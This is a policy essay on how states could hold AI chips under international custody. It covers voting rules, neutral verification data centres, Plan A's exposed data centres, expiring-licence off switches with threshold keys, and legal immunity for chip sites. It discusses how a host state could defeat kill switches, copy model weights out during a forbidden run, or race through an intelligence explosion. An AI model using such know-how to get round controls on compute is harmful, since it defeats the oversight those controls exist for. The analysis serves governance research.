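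The voting rules come from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network in the 1960s. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted partners to help win over developing countries during the Cold War. The first agreements, in 1964, gave each member votes according to its expected use of the system, estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1%, a share that would shrink as new members joined but could never fall below 50.5%.

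The United States still needed another 12.5% of the votes on fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant persuading at least some Europeans. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

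Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. It is much weaker evidence about seizure, because its satellites were in orbit, where no member hosted them, and members could own the ground stations in their own countries. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that it had not worked out how to enforce members' commitments, especially if one member gained a decisive advantage.

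In the 2026 version, the United States has 52% of the shares and the other eight founders together have 15%. Countries that obey the training ban without joining together receive 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%, though companies that invest get no votes. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

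Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need the support of five others to take a major decision, and any four could block it. This would limit American power, but the other members could not take a major decision without the United States, because they could never reach two thirds of the votes on their own. The draft also counts enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself, much as it could under MIRI's draft.

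Forethought's draft would give the United States a majority of the shares and half the computing because Forethought doubts that the United States would accept less. That doubt is probably justified, but the concessions that might persuade the United States to join would also leave it best placed to take over. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include guards or access to the buildings, so the United States could apparently use its majority to decide those matters as well.

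Belfield leaves out voting because he concluded that unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by money each risked either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects allies to negotiate their terms before joining, raise objections during the project and leave if they are unhappy. In *Taking control* (2023), Hausenloy and colleagues promise "democratic oversight" for MAGIC but do not explain who would vote or how.

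### Getting into the building, and getting out of the project

MAGIC has the most detailed rules on access. Its systems would not be connected to the internet, and the site would have patrols, cameras and biometric locks. Scientists would work in separate groups so that few of them saw the whole project. They would undergo background checks and continuing surveillance of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere.

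These rules are meant to stop spies and thieves and would do little against Singapore's army. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would employ the guards, or what would happen if Singapore closed the site or a member withdrew. MAGIC would need terms at least as detailed as those for the uranium bank in Kazakhstan, because it would be the most valuable research site in the world.

Forethought's proposal for a multinational AGI project does more to guard against a hostile host. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres in case the United States took full control after the project had created AGI. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

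Dividing the weights, like keeping the keys abroad, would protect a stored model better than one in use. It would not stop the host from training a new model, so the kill switches would have to do that.

Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty, and the voting rules could undermine the switches. If using a switch counted as enforcement, the United States could veto it. The treaty would have to let other founders act without a vote, and it would have to specify how many of them must agree. If one were enough, any founder could stop everyone's work over an unrelated dispute. Getting most of them to agree, however, might take longer than a short training run. The IOCCR plan suggests letting about 30% of members switch off a site, though it leaves open a higher figure.

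An unhappy ally could leave Belfield's project and withdraw its money and cooperation, but this right would be of little use because the chips would stay in the United States under American guard. Belfield does not say whether the ally would get any chips or compensation. Its position would be roughly like Iran's in Eurodif, although an ally such as the Netherlands or Japan could at least threaten to withhold equipment for making the next generation of chips.

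Forethought's draft has no exit clause. It sets out an interim arrangement, which the members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with an interim arrangement, which put off the hardest arguments so that work could start. Its members could expect the American lead in satellites to shrink, and they got better terms in 1973. However, a country that controlled the first AGI might have no reason to renegotiate.

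### A small neutral site that only checks

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a much narrower use for a neutral data centre, where rivals could check each other's AI work without seeing each other's secrets. The paper calls such a facility a neutral mutually verified data centre.

Suppose the United States wants to show China that a training run in Virginia obeyed the rules, without revealing the model. During the run, equipment in Virginia produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data. The codes reveal nothing about the data, but would not match it if anyone changed it later. China receives the codes. The United States later sends encrypted records of the run to the neutral data centre, where a computer checks that they match the codes and then applies tests that China has prepared in secret. Both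 governments learn the result, and the centre deletes the records.

Some recent chips can already produce such commitments through a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Special network equipment could also produce them by recording all data sent between machines, though this needs more research. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

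The two rivals would inspect every part of the neutral building and then control it together. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent. Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy, which the owner can guard but the host can still take by force. They think any agreement has to assume that the host might seize the site.

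Like the checking site that Scher and Thiergart discuss, this centre needs far fewer chips than a full custody scheme because states do all their ordinary work in their own countries. Harack and colleagues give no number. If the tests took 1% of the computing power of 400,000 chips, 4,000 chips would be enough. A host that seized those would need about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

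The host would be more interested in the secrets passing through the site. A seizure at the wrong moment might give it the records or weights of a leading American or Chinese model, so each side would want to be able to wipe the memory. Apart from that risk, the loss would be tolerable, because both rivals would keep their own chips and inspections would stop only until another site took over. Harack and colleagues recommend having several sites in different countries, so that no single host could demand concessions by threatening to close one.

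The data centre may still be too difficult to build. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly shown how to secure a data centre against the most capable governments, and jointly inspecting every component would make that harder. They still think construction could start soon, and that a centre with such a narrow purpose could perhaps operate with no outside connection.

One option is to use neutral data centres for ordinary AI development as well, which would amount to the full custody scheme. Development and checks would then happen in the same place, inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor, and each country would lose a deposit if it left the agreement. Rival countries could start by placing a small share of their chips there and increase it in equal steps as they gained confidence.

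### A shared supercomputer in Finland

Governments already own supercomputers together, though none of these machines was built to make rivals keep their agreements. Belfield mentions the European Union's EuroHPC programme as something a more dispersed allied project could build on. EuroHPC owns supercomputers in member countries. One of them, LUMI, is in Kajaani, Finland, in a data centre run by CSC, a state-backed Finnish computing company. EuroHPC allots half of LUMI's computing time to users across Europe. Finland and the other countries that helped pay for LUMI divide the other half according to their contributions. EuroHPC can transfer a machine to its host after several years.

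LUMI's arrangement settles ownership and computing time more clearly than any of the AGI proposals do. It works partly because the stakes are low. LUMI has about 12,000 processors, each slower than an H100, so the large run would take several years on it. Finland's partners are friendly countries, most of them in the EU, and they have other computers. LUMI is therefore a useful model for an agreement on sharing costs and time, but it doesn't show how a host would behave if seizing the machine could change the balance of power.

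### Concentration, leaks and deadlock

A joint facility gathers in one place the chips, the best models and the people who understand them, all of which a government planning a seizure would want. Hausenloy and colleagues would partly address this risk by allowing a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of one site, though they warn that it would be harder to secure and control. Whether a network is worth these drawbacks depends on how well training works across long distances. If training across sites takes twice as long, as in the experiment Belfield cites, members of a lawful project would have to buy twice as many chips to finish on time.

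Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will soon lose very little efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic because it would force inspectors to watch small data centres as well as large ones. It would mostly help a joint project, since the members could spread their chips over many countries while losing little efficiency. But it would also make it easier for hosts that had seized chips to pool them.

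The danger of leaks is harder to answer. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union in the American bomb programme. Several of the other spies were American, so keeping allies out would not have solved the problem. He also argues that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest partners, and that the project could adopt the same precautions. Even so, he ranks an allied project below a purely American one on security. It would also be harder to set up than either an American or a corporate project.

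The precautions would slow research. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign governments. Protection against governments might mean that scientists worked in windowless rooms without their phones and asked permission to attend conferences abroad. Many would probably refuse. Slower research could help a project meant to enforce a cap, but it would be unwelcome to governments that had joined to get ahead.

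Leaks would be a particular problem for MAGIC because it would do research on safer kinds of AI. One approach is to build smaller models with the same abilities, which might be easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that anyone who applied the same methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful. They would therefore let many countries join the ban and share the benefits, but admit few people to the most advanced research. The excluded countries would have to trust the ones inside, yet a joint facility is needed largely because countries lack that trust.

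Sharing some information also has advantages. Belfield argues that a government could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI if it first had to persuade several allies and companies. Members would know when a large run would start, how long it would last and how much computing it would use, and they could tell China some of this without revealing how the model worked. These details would also help members notice preparations for a seizure, provided the host did not control all the reports.

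Vetoes create the opposite problem, deadlock. This is harmless or even useful when members are deciding on a new training run, but dangerous when the project has to act, for example to shut down a site whose host has started expelling foreign staff. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a sensible way to settle a budget, but would be too slow to stop the 45-day breakout in the earlier example.

An agreement could reduce this risk by letting a minority of members halt the chips, while requiring a large majority to approve a large training run or restart a site. The IOCCR plan partly does this by letting a minority of members pause development or use the off switches. However, a halt would also disrupt everyone who uses the chips for ordinary work. If 30% of the members could halt a site that a continent's hospitals and banks relied on, they could use that power to win a dispute about tariffs. They would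 have much less to threaten if the joint facility did only research and members kept everyday computing at home.

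## Placing chips within a rival's reach so that they can be disabled

States would choose neutral custody or joint ownership to keep chips safe from seizure. By contrast, in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed putting new data centres where a rival could easily overrun them, so that nobody would have the chips if the agreement collapsed.

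*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes placing chips within a rival's reach. It is a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States then builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal breaks down, each country can attack the other's new chips without striking its homeland.

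### Why the plan lets the stock grow

MIRI's draft treaty would hold training below a fixed ceiling, while Plan A would let AI improve slowly, preferably through more chips rather than better algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the reasons. Algorithms leak to secret projects, while inspectors can count and guard chips. Extra chips also let developers use safer methods that need more computation. For example, a model that reasons in readable words may need ten times as much computation as one whose reasoning nobody can follow.

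The drawback is that the chips would still be there if the deal failed. Kokotajlo gave an example in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the United States was a year away from superintelligence when it signed the deal in 2029, it would have so many more chips by 2033 that it might be only a month away.

Tom Davidson estimates in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that each tenfold increase in the world's computing capacity makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. In the paper's scenario, capacity grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about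 two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The plan therefore needs a way to get rid of the new chips quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, says older chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. He reports that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Each side would also keep a reserve in "cold storage", which its rival would leave alone. The reserves would match the balance of power before the deal, which Davidson gives as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

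Davidson describes nearly all American data centres as being in Mongolia, while Kokotajlo says the rule covers only new ones. This difference will matter little by 2033 if the stock of chips grows a hundredfold, because chips from before the deal would then be only about 1% of the total.

### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

This arrangement has been called mutually assured compute destruction, after the mutually assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Suppose the United States starts a forbidden training run in Mongolia. Research data centres have to publish their activity as it happens, so China should notice quickly. China protests and threatens, and if the United States carries on, it sends troops to take the site. The American staff cannot hold it, so they wreck the chips before leaving. China has to expect the United States to do the same to China's chips in Canada.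 Both countries are then left with their reserves, and if they start racing again, they do so at roughly the speed of 2030.

Destroying a rival's chips would do enormous damage to both sides. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be that high for both, so that a government would do it only to stop something worse than losing its own chips. Governments should settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy, and no government should be able to wipe out a rival's computing over a tariff.

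The authors chose countries next to the rival because they expect a distant site to go wrong in one of several ways. The two sides might fight a war over it, one of them might seize and keep it, or both might leave it alone because the consequences of attacking would be too severe, and the chips would survive. If the site were next to China, the Americans would have no hope of defending it and would probably destroy it themselves, so no one would need to bomb it. Kokotajlo contrasts this with the data centres in northern Virginia, near Washington. China would have to fire missiles at those, which could easily start a world war.

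*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is an older proposal that includes missile strikes on data centres. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI with preventive sabotage. They think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so something like MAIM already exists. They mainly advise governments to make it more stable by saying in advance how they would escalate, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and by building those centres far from cities.

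| | MAIM | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | None needed, though rivals could formally accept it | A verified deal between the United States and China, later with other countries |
| Where the chips are | In the owner's own country, preferably far from cities | New ones next to the rival; older ones in inspected data centres |
| How a rival stops a project | Sabotage, from cyberattacks to military strikes | Withholding codes that the chips need, or sending troops so that the staff wreck them |
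| What the attacker risks | Retaliation of any kind, possibly war with a nuclear power | Mainly the loss of its own new chips |

*5 Plan A scenarios* calls MAIM "full deterrence" and describes a scenario in which the two sides agree that each may take strong action when the other seems to be moving towards superintelligence. Even under such an agreement, if the American government seized a data centre in Virginia, China would have to attack American soil to disable it. Plan A makes such an attack less dangerous by placing the chips outside American territory.

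### Protecting a site or leaving it exposed

Under neutral custody, the chips should stay intact and usable by their owners during a crisis, so a good host can defend its territory or has allies that will. Under Plan A, by contrast, a neighbouring rival should be able to disable the chips, so the host must be unable or unwilling to keep the rival's troops out. The IAEA may protect its store in Kazakhstan against seizure, but a Plan A treaty would presumably need Mongolia to promise not to resist Chinese troops on their way to the data centres.

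Placing chips within a rival's reach solves one problem that the "strategic balance" of 1946 left open, because the rival can respond to a seizure by destroying the chips, without creating a second forbidden model.

But the chips could also be lost even if nobody cheats. Kokotajlo lists a war over Taiwan among the ways the deal might collapse, and in that case both countries would lose years of investment over a dispute unrelated to AI. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%.

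### Whether the neighbour could take the chips intact

The plan depends on the owner's staff destroying the chips before the neighbour reaches them. In the running example of 400,000 chips, the United States would have 200,000 in Mongolia and China would have 200,000 in Canada. The table shows how long China would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it captured the Mongolian site, not counting any delay before the run starts.

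| Share of the chips wrecked | Chips left | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 29 days |
| 50% | 100,000 | 58 days |
| 90% | 20,000 | 10 months |
| 99% | 2,000 | 8 years |

The staff would not have to destroy every chip, but destroying half of them would not be enough. The share they would have to destroy rises as the stock grows. If the United States had a hundred times as many chips in Mongolia, destroying 99% of them would still leave China with 200,000.

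The staff might not disable the chips. At 2025 prices the 200,000 chips would have cost about $6 billion, and a few engineers and managers might have only hours to decide whether the troops at the border were invading or conducting an exercise. Machinery that destroys the chips automatically would be quicker, but a fault or a saboteur could set it off in peacetime.

If the destruction failed, Plan A would leave the United States worse off than if it had built the data centres at home, where China could hardly have captured the chips. A host like Mongolia would need many months to assemble a team to use them, but the plan deliberately puts the data centres within reach of China, the neighbour that could use the chips soonest because it already has the engineers.

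The cheating state might also defend the site. Davidson suggests that it could prepare to disrupt its rival's military operations, fly in troops to guard its data centres, and secretly disable any shutdown mechanism in the chips. He proposes banning the owner's forces from the area around the site and from anywhere near the host country. Mongolia suits such a ban because it borders only China and Russia, so the United States would struggle to send reinforcements there. But a state that needed only 14 hours would not have to hold the site for long.

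Davidson also expects a cheating state to keep copying its model's weights and its research results out of the site during the run. Even if China destroyed every chip in Mongolia, the United States might already have the new model at home, with a reserve of chips to run it on.

### Who would gain by striking

In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Davidson points out that the same reasoning works against Plan A, because the plan depends on a state attacking if its rival cheats, and the threat of retaliation protects the cheater. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy the Chinese ones.

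If the United States cheats, China can either destroy the American chips and lose its own, or keep its chips and race from behind. Destruction would do immediate and certain damage to China's economy. That damage would extend beyond data centres, because the plan also puts chip factories and industrial robots where the rival can destroy them, so that a cheating state cannot quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s these assets would make up most of the physical economy. Destruction also might not improve China's position in the race. Davidson gives the 2040 shares of computing as 35% for the United States and 20% for China, a ratio of less than two to one. With only the reserves left, the ratio would be ten to one.

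When Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection in an interview, Kokotajlo accepted that a government might back down. In his example, a new American president believes that companies have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so they let it happen and hope it goes well. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than having no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the risk. He expects that governments would accept the economic damage if the danger looked bad enough.

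His answer is reasonable for a dispute that builds up over months, but it assumes that governments would judge the danger correctly and have time to act. Kokotajlo himself calls misjudgement by regulators his greatest concern, and if an intelligence explosion can finish overnight, a government that deliberates for three days will act too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once the stock has grown large enough. This would prevent delay, but a single false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

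Nuclear powers can tell when they are under attack. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, the reviewer describes how radar stations from Siberia to Greenland can detect missiles, and how each side knows that the other has such stations. Detecting a dangerous AI project would be less certain, because it would depend on experts who often disagree concluding that one was probably under way. Publishing research logs would give the experts better evidence, but they could still disagree about what it meant.

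The same reviewer worries about governments that destroy chips for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from having both sides' chips destroyed. China might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction on a whim. Davidson's figures suggest that the United States would have more chips left after a collapse. Each country might therefore think it would gain from one, and both might act on that belief even if they were wrong.

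Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable sites invite pre-emptive attack, seizure, sabotage and hasty destruction in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons would survive a first strike, so nobody has to launch in a hurry. Data centres in Mongolia would not survive a first strike, so a government that expected to lose them soon would have a reason to start the forbidden run at once. With 200,000 chips, the run would take 29 days, and the government probably could not finish it before troops arrived. With the chips of 2040 it might, so the plan becomes less stable the longer it lasts.

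The plan also has very few steps between a dispute and the destruction of both sides' chips. *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The reviewer objects that states normally sign agreements to get a better procedure than this, and that they would want to know the rules before giving a rival the power to damage their economies.

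One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. He would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed one. Until then, he thinks open research and the threat of destruction are a large improvement on the present, even if governments have to improvise in each case. The reviewer answered that the lack of rules would stop governments from signing, because an official in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite risk from the other country.

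The reviewer has the stronger argument. Kazakhstan and the IAEA agreed on arbitration for a uranium storehouse that nobody has ever used, and two rivals are very unlikely to accept less for most of their chips. Arbitration would be too slow for an emergency, but it could settle a disagreement like the one in 2031, when both sides had months.

### Why Canada or Mongolia would agree

Friedman complains that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests. Kokotajlo partly answered this in the interview, saying that he isn't committed to these two countries and that the rivals could find another if Canada refused. He thinks many governments would want the role because it brings money and influence. Mongolia has no AI industry and might fear being left out. In return for the land, it could ask to see inside the data centres or to own some of them.

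Mongolia's government wants data centres and hopes to attract AI companies with cold winters, which reduce the cost of cooling, and with wind and solar power, according to Adiya's *Mongolia’s AI Data Center Ambition Needs More Than Cold Air*. The country depends on copper and coal exports and would like to sell something else. But hosting ordinary data centres does not require a country to agree that its neighbour may invade to get at them. Hosting can be dangerous even without such a treaty. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in early March 2026, according to an Associated Press story listed in Fortune's *Data centers*.

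Canada would be harder to persuade. It is richer, so the money would matter less, and its government would have to tell voters that American forces might one day cross the border to seize foreign property. In 2025 President Trump talked repeatedly about making Canada the 51st American state. Rodriguez said that if she were Canadian, she would probably protest quite a lot.

Canada also has many AI researchers, which Mongolia lacks, and it is an American ally. China might reasonably see chips in Canada as already under American control. The United States would have a similar worry about Mongolia, which sells most of its exports to China.

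Kokotajlo acknowledges that each host would gain some hard power, because it could itself destroy or seize the data centres. He expects long negotiations over who may destroy what, and says the talks could fail on this point.

Deciding where to put data centres would be even harder with more AI powers. Davidson asks where Europe's would go if Europe caught up. Some would presumably be near the United States and some near China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's chips, and could not by itself stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

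### Switches that stop the chips from working

Plan A's second method needs no troops. The chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from the rival country, so American chips would stop working if China stopped sending codes. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods. Some politicians may distrust a technical device that somebody could secretly disable, while others would refuse to build in Mongolia.

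A switch that disables the chips avoids the conflict between protecting a site and exposing it. A neutral host could guard the building however heavily it liked, and the chips would still stop working if the host seized them. Unlike wrecked chips, they could be restarted after the crisis. Because the shutdown is reversible, a government is more likely to carry out a threat to disable the chips, but also more likely to make that threat over something trivial.

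The simplest off-switch is remote deactivation, in which a key-holder sends an order and the chips stop. A host that has seized the site can defeat it by cutting the data cables before the order arrives. With an expiring licence, each chip holds a signed code with an end date and stops when the code runs out, unless it has received a new one. Cutting the cables would also block new codes, so the chips would still stop once their current codes ran out.

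The length of the licence determines how much a state can compute after the last renewal. With 400,000 chips at the optimistic speed assumed earlier, and a training run that is ready to start, the amounts are:

| Licence lasts | Most computation before it expires | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Slightly above the ceiling in MIRI's draft |
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 340 times the draft's limit on further training |
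| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Nearly half of the large run |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Two large runs |

A weekly licence would be enough against a host that needed months to assemble a team, but licences would have to be much shorter against the United States or China. If they lasted only an hour, any network fault that took longer to repair would cut off every hospital and bank that uses the site.

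### Sharing the key among several states

If one rival holds the only key, it can shut down the other's chips at any time. In Plan A the other can do the same, which may restrain them both. In a neutral country that houses several owners' chips together, the owners could divide the key so that a renewal needs approval from k of n key-holders.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a reliable way to split a key among several holders. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five holders gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two holders learn nothing about it, because for every possible height, some parabola passes through both their points and crosses the axis at that height. If k holders are required, the curve is a polynomial of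 degree k − 1. Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, and can let the holders sign a renewal together without ever assembling the whole key in one place.

If a renewal needs signatures from k of n holders, the choice of k involves two risks. One is blackmail, in which n − k + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing to renew until they get a concession. The other is collusion, in which a host seizes the site and persuades k holders to keep renewing. Raising k makes collusion harder but blackmail easier, because it takes more holders to keep the chips running and fewer to stop them.

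Suppose there are five holders, the host is not one of them, and each has a 10% chance of joining a blackmail attempt and a 10% chance of siding with a host that has seized the chips. The 10% is invented and only serves to compare the rules. If the holders decide independently, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Risk of blackmail | Holders the host must win over | Risk of collusion |
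|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |

The two risks are equal when three of the five holders must agree to keep the chips running. The IOCCR plan, under which about 30% of members could switch off a site, is closest to a four-of-five rule, under which any two holders could stop the chips. Such a rule protects well against a host with allies but leaves the owners more open to blackmail.

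In practice the holders would not decide independently. If two of the five are close allies and always act together, the risk of each kind of abuse under 3 of 5 rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. Giving the host a key is worse, because the host then needs only two partners to keep the chips running. Adding independent holders is the only way to reduce both risks. With 5 of 9 and the same 10% chance for each holder, each risk falls to about 0.09%, but this requires nine independent governments that can all answer within the licence period.

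The United States and China may not accept any of these rules. Under the 3-of-5 rule, China could not stop an American violation unless two other holders also refused to renew, and it might consider three of the holders friendly to the United States. If both rivals insisted that every renewal carry their own signatures, no host could collude with just one of them, but either rival alone could shut down the site. This would recreate the mutual threat in Plan A, though carrying it out would do less damage.

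The rule could also vary by site. A low k would suit a site that serves hospitals, where blackmail is the greater worry, and a high k would suit a large training cluster. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly examines which machines and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. But the chips that serve hospitals can also train models, so the site with the low k would have to be small.

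### How close the hardware is

Most published estimates are for monitoring equipment, not off switches. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, while chips that can prove their location remotely need more advanced technology. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware. A year later, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

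These figures are optimistic and come from people who want the technology to exist. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment is less encouraging, with many essential systems not yet in existence and important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring not started or behind schedule.

An off switch has to keep working while the state that holds the chips tries to get round it. A monitor only has to reveal tampering, and if it stops reporting, that is already a warning. The two to five years, plus refitting, that Scher and colleagues expect for secure chips is therefore probably the better guide to how long a switch would take, though a state with physical possession and enough time may be able to defeat present protections.

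It is safer to treat a switch as a delay, part of D in the breakout formula, than as a guarantee. A host that needed six months to assemble a team and six months to defeat the switch could do both at once, so the switch would add little to the roughly 195 days it already needed. If a rival sent engineers and the team was ready in 30 days, breakout would take about 45 days without the switch but still about 195 with it.

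## Laws and dependencies that restrain a host state

A treaty can make it illegal for a host state to seize foreign-owned chips, and suppliers can refuse to send spare parts, software and new chips to a host that seizes them anyway. But lawsuits take years and chips wear out slowly, so a host that seized a large site could finish a forbidden training run before either measure had much effect.

### Chips owned by a company, a state or an international body

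The legal protection of chips depends first on who owns them, and chips owned by private companies have the least. International law lets a state take a foreign company's property for a public purpose if it pays compensation and doesn't discriminate, so a host state could lawfully seize a company's chips.

A company whose chips were seized could sue in the host's courts. If its home state has an investment treaty with the host, it could usually go to international arbitrators instead, who mostly award money and rarely order a state to return property. Big cases take years. The majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia broke up, filed their claims in 2005 and won about $50 billion in 2014, which Russia refused to pay. Even if the host paid promptly, it would still have any model it had trained on the chips.

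Property that belongs to a foreign government is safer from the host's courts, at least if it serves a public function, as an embassy does. Many countries let creditors claim foreign government property used for business, and a data centre that sells computing time might well count. This immunity also mainly restrains judges, so it offers less protection against a seizure ordered by a minister or a general. The owner state could protest, retaliate, or go to the International Court of Justice if both states accept the court's authority over the dispute. Neither the United States nor China accepts that authority for disputes in general.

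International organisations usually have the broadest immunity, because their members write it into a treaty. The agreement on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the United Nations text, protects the tribunal's property from seizure and expropriation by the executive, the courts or the legislature, "wherever located and by whomsoever held". That wording would cover chips held by an outside operator. The International Criminal Court has similar protection. Under the Austrian Parliament's text of the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities*, the winner of a lawsuit cannot take the court's property even if the court has waived its immunity. The uranium bank in Kazakhstan has much the same immunities.

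| Owner of the chips | Main protection | Main weakness | Remedy after a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Right to compensation | The host may take the chips if it pays | Local courts or arbitration, usually for money |
| Foreign state | Immunity from the host's courts | Business property may not qualify | Diplomacy, retaliation, or an international court if both states accept it |
| International organisation | Treaty immunity from courts, government and parliament | No troops to enforce it | Arbitration under the treaty, and pressure from members |

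An agreement could therefore improve the chips' legal position without moving them, by transferring title to an international body. Companies would want payment, and their governments would have to trust the body. A treaty could also give the same immunity to chips that companies still own.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia already has this kind of immunity for a room of government servers in Luxembourg. According to Euronews (2019), this "data embassy" would keep the state and its main public services running if somebody wiped out the servers in Estonia.

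Estonia wanted a special treaty with Luxembourg because it was unclear whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects embassies, would cover servers. Laura Kask said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Its full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament.

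Luxembourg leases Estonia the space and protects it as well as it protects its own. Luxembourg's officials, including police and soldiers, may not enter without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune "from every form of legal process", and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications. If the network fails, Estonia's servers get the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

Some terms of Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia are better than Kazakhstan's. If one side fails to appoint an arbitrator within three months of notice of the claim, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, which makes stalling harder. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and afterwards Luxembourg may hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative. If nobody can identify that representative, which could happen if another country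 occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must protect the equipment and data as it protects its own archives until a legal representative appears. A chip treaty would need a similar rule for an owner whose government had collapsed or split.

Emergencies are again the weak point. The agreement presumes Estonia's approval in case of fire or any other emergency that requires immediate action and could endanger safety, but doesn't specify who decides whether an emergency qualifies. It also gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest an Estonian technician under its ordinary laws. At a chip site, immunity for the engineers may matter more than immunity for the building.

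Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the site is not legally an embassy. The agreement falls under international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's. Estonia's legal position is therefore more modest than its chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, suggested when he told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

The same text would fit AI chips badly. It defines the equipment as Estonian property used "for the storage of data and information systems", and both governments have to agree on what the equipment includes. A cluster of 100,000 processors training a model is hard to describe as storage. Another article forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose, so a host that wanted the chips could claim that the owner had broken the agreement first. A chip treaty would have to name computation and list the permitted uses.

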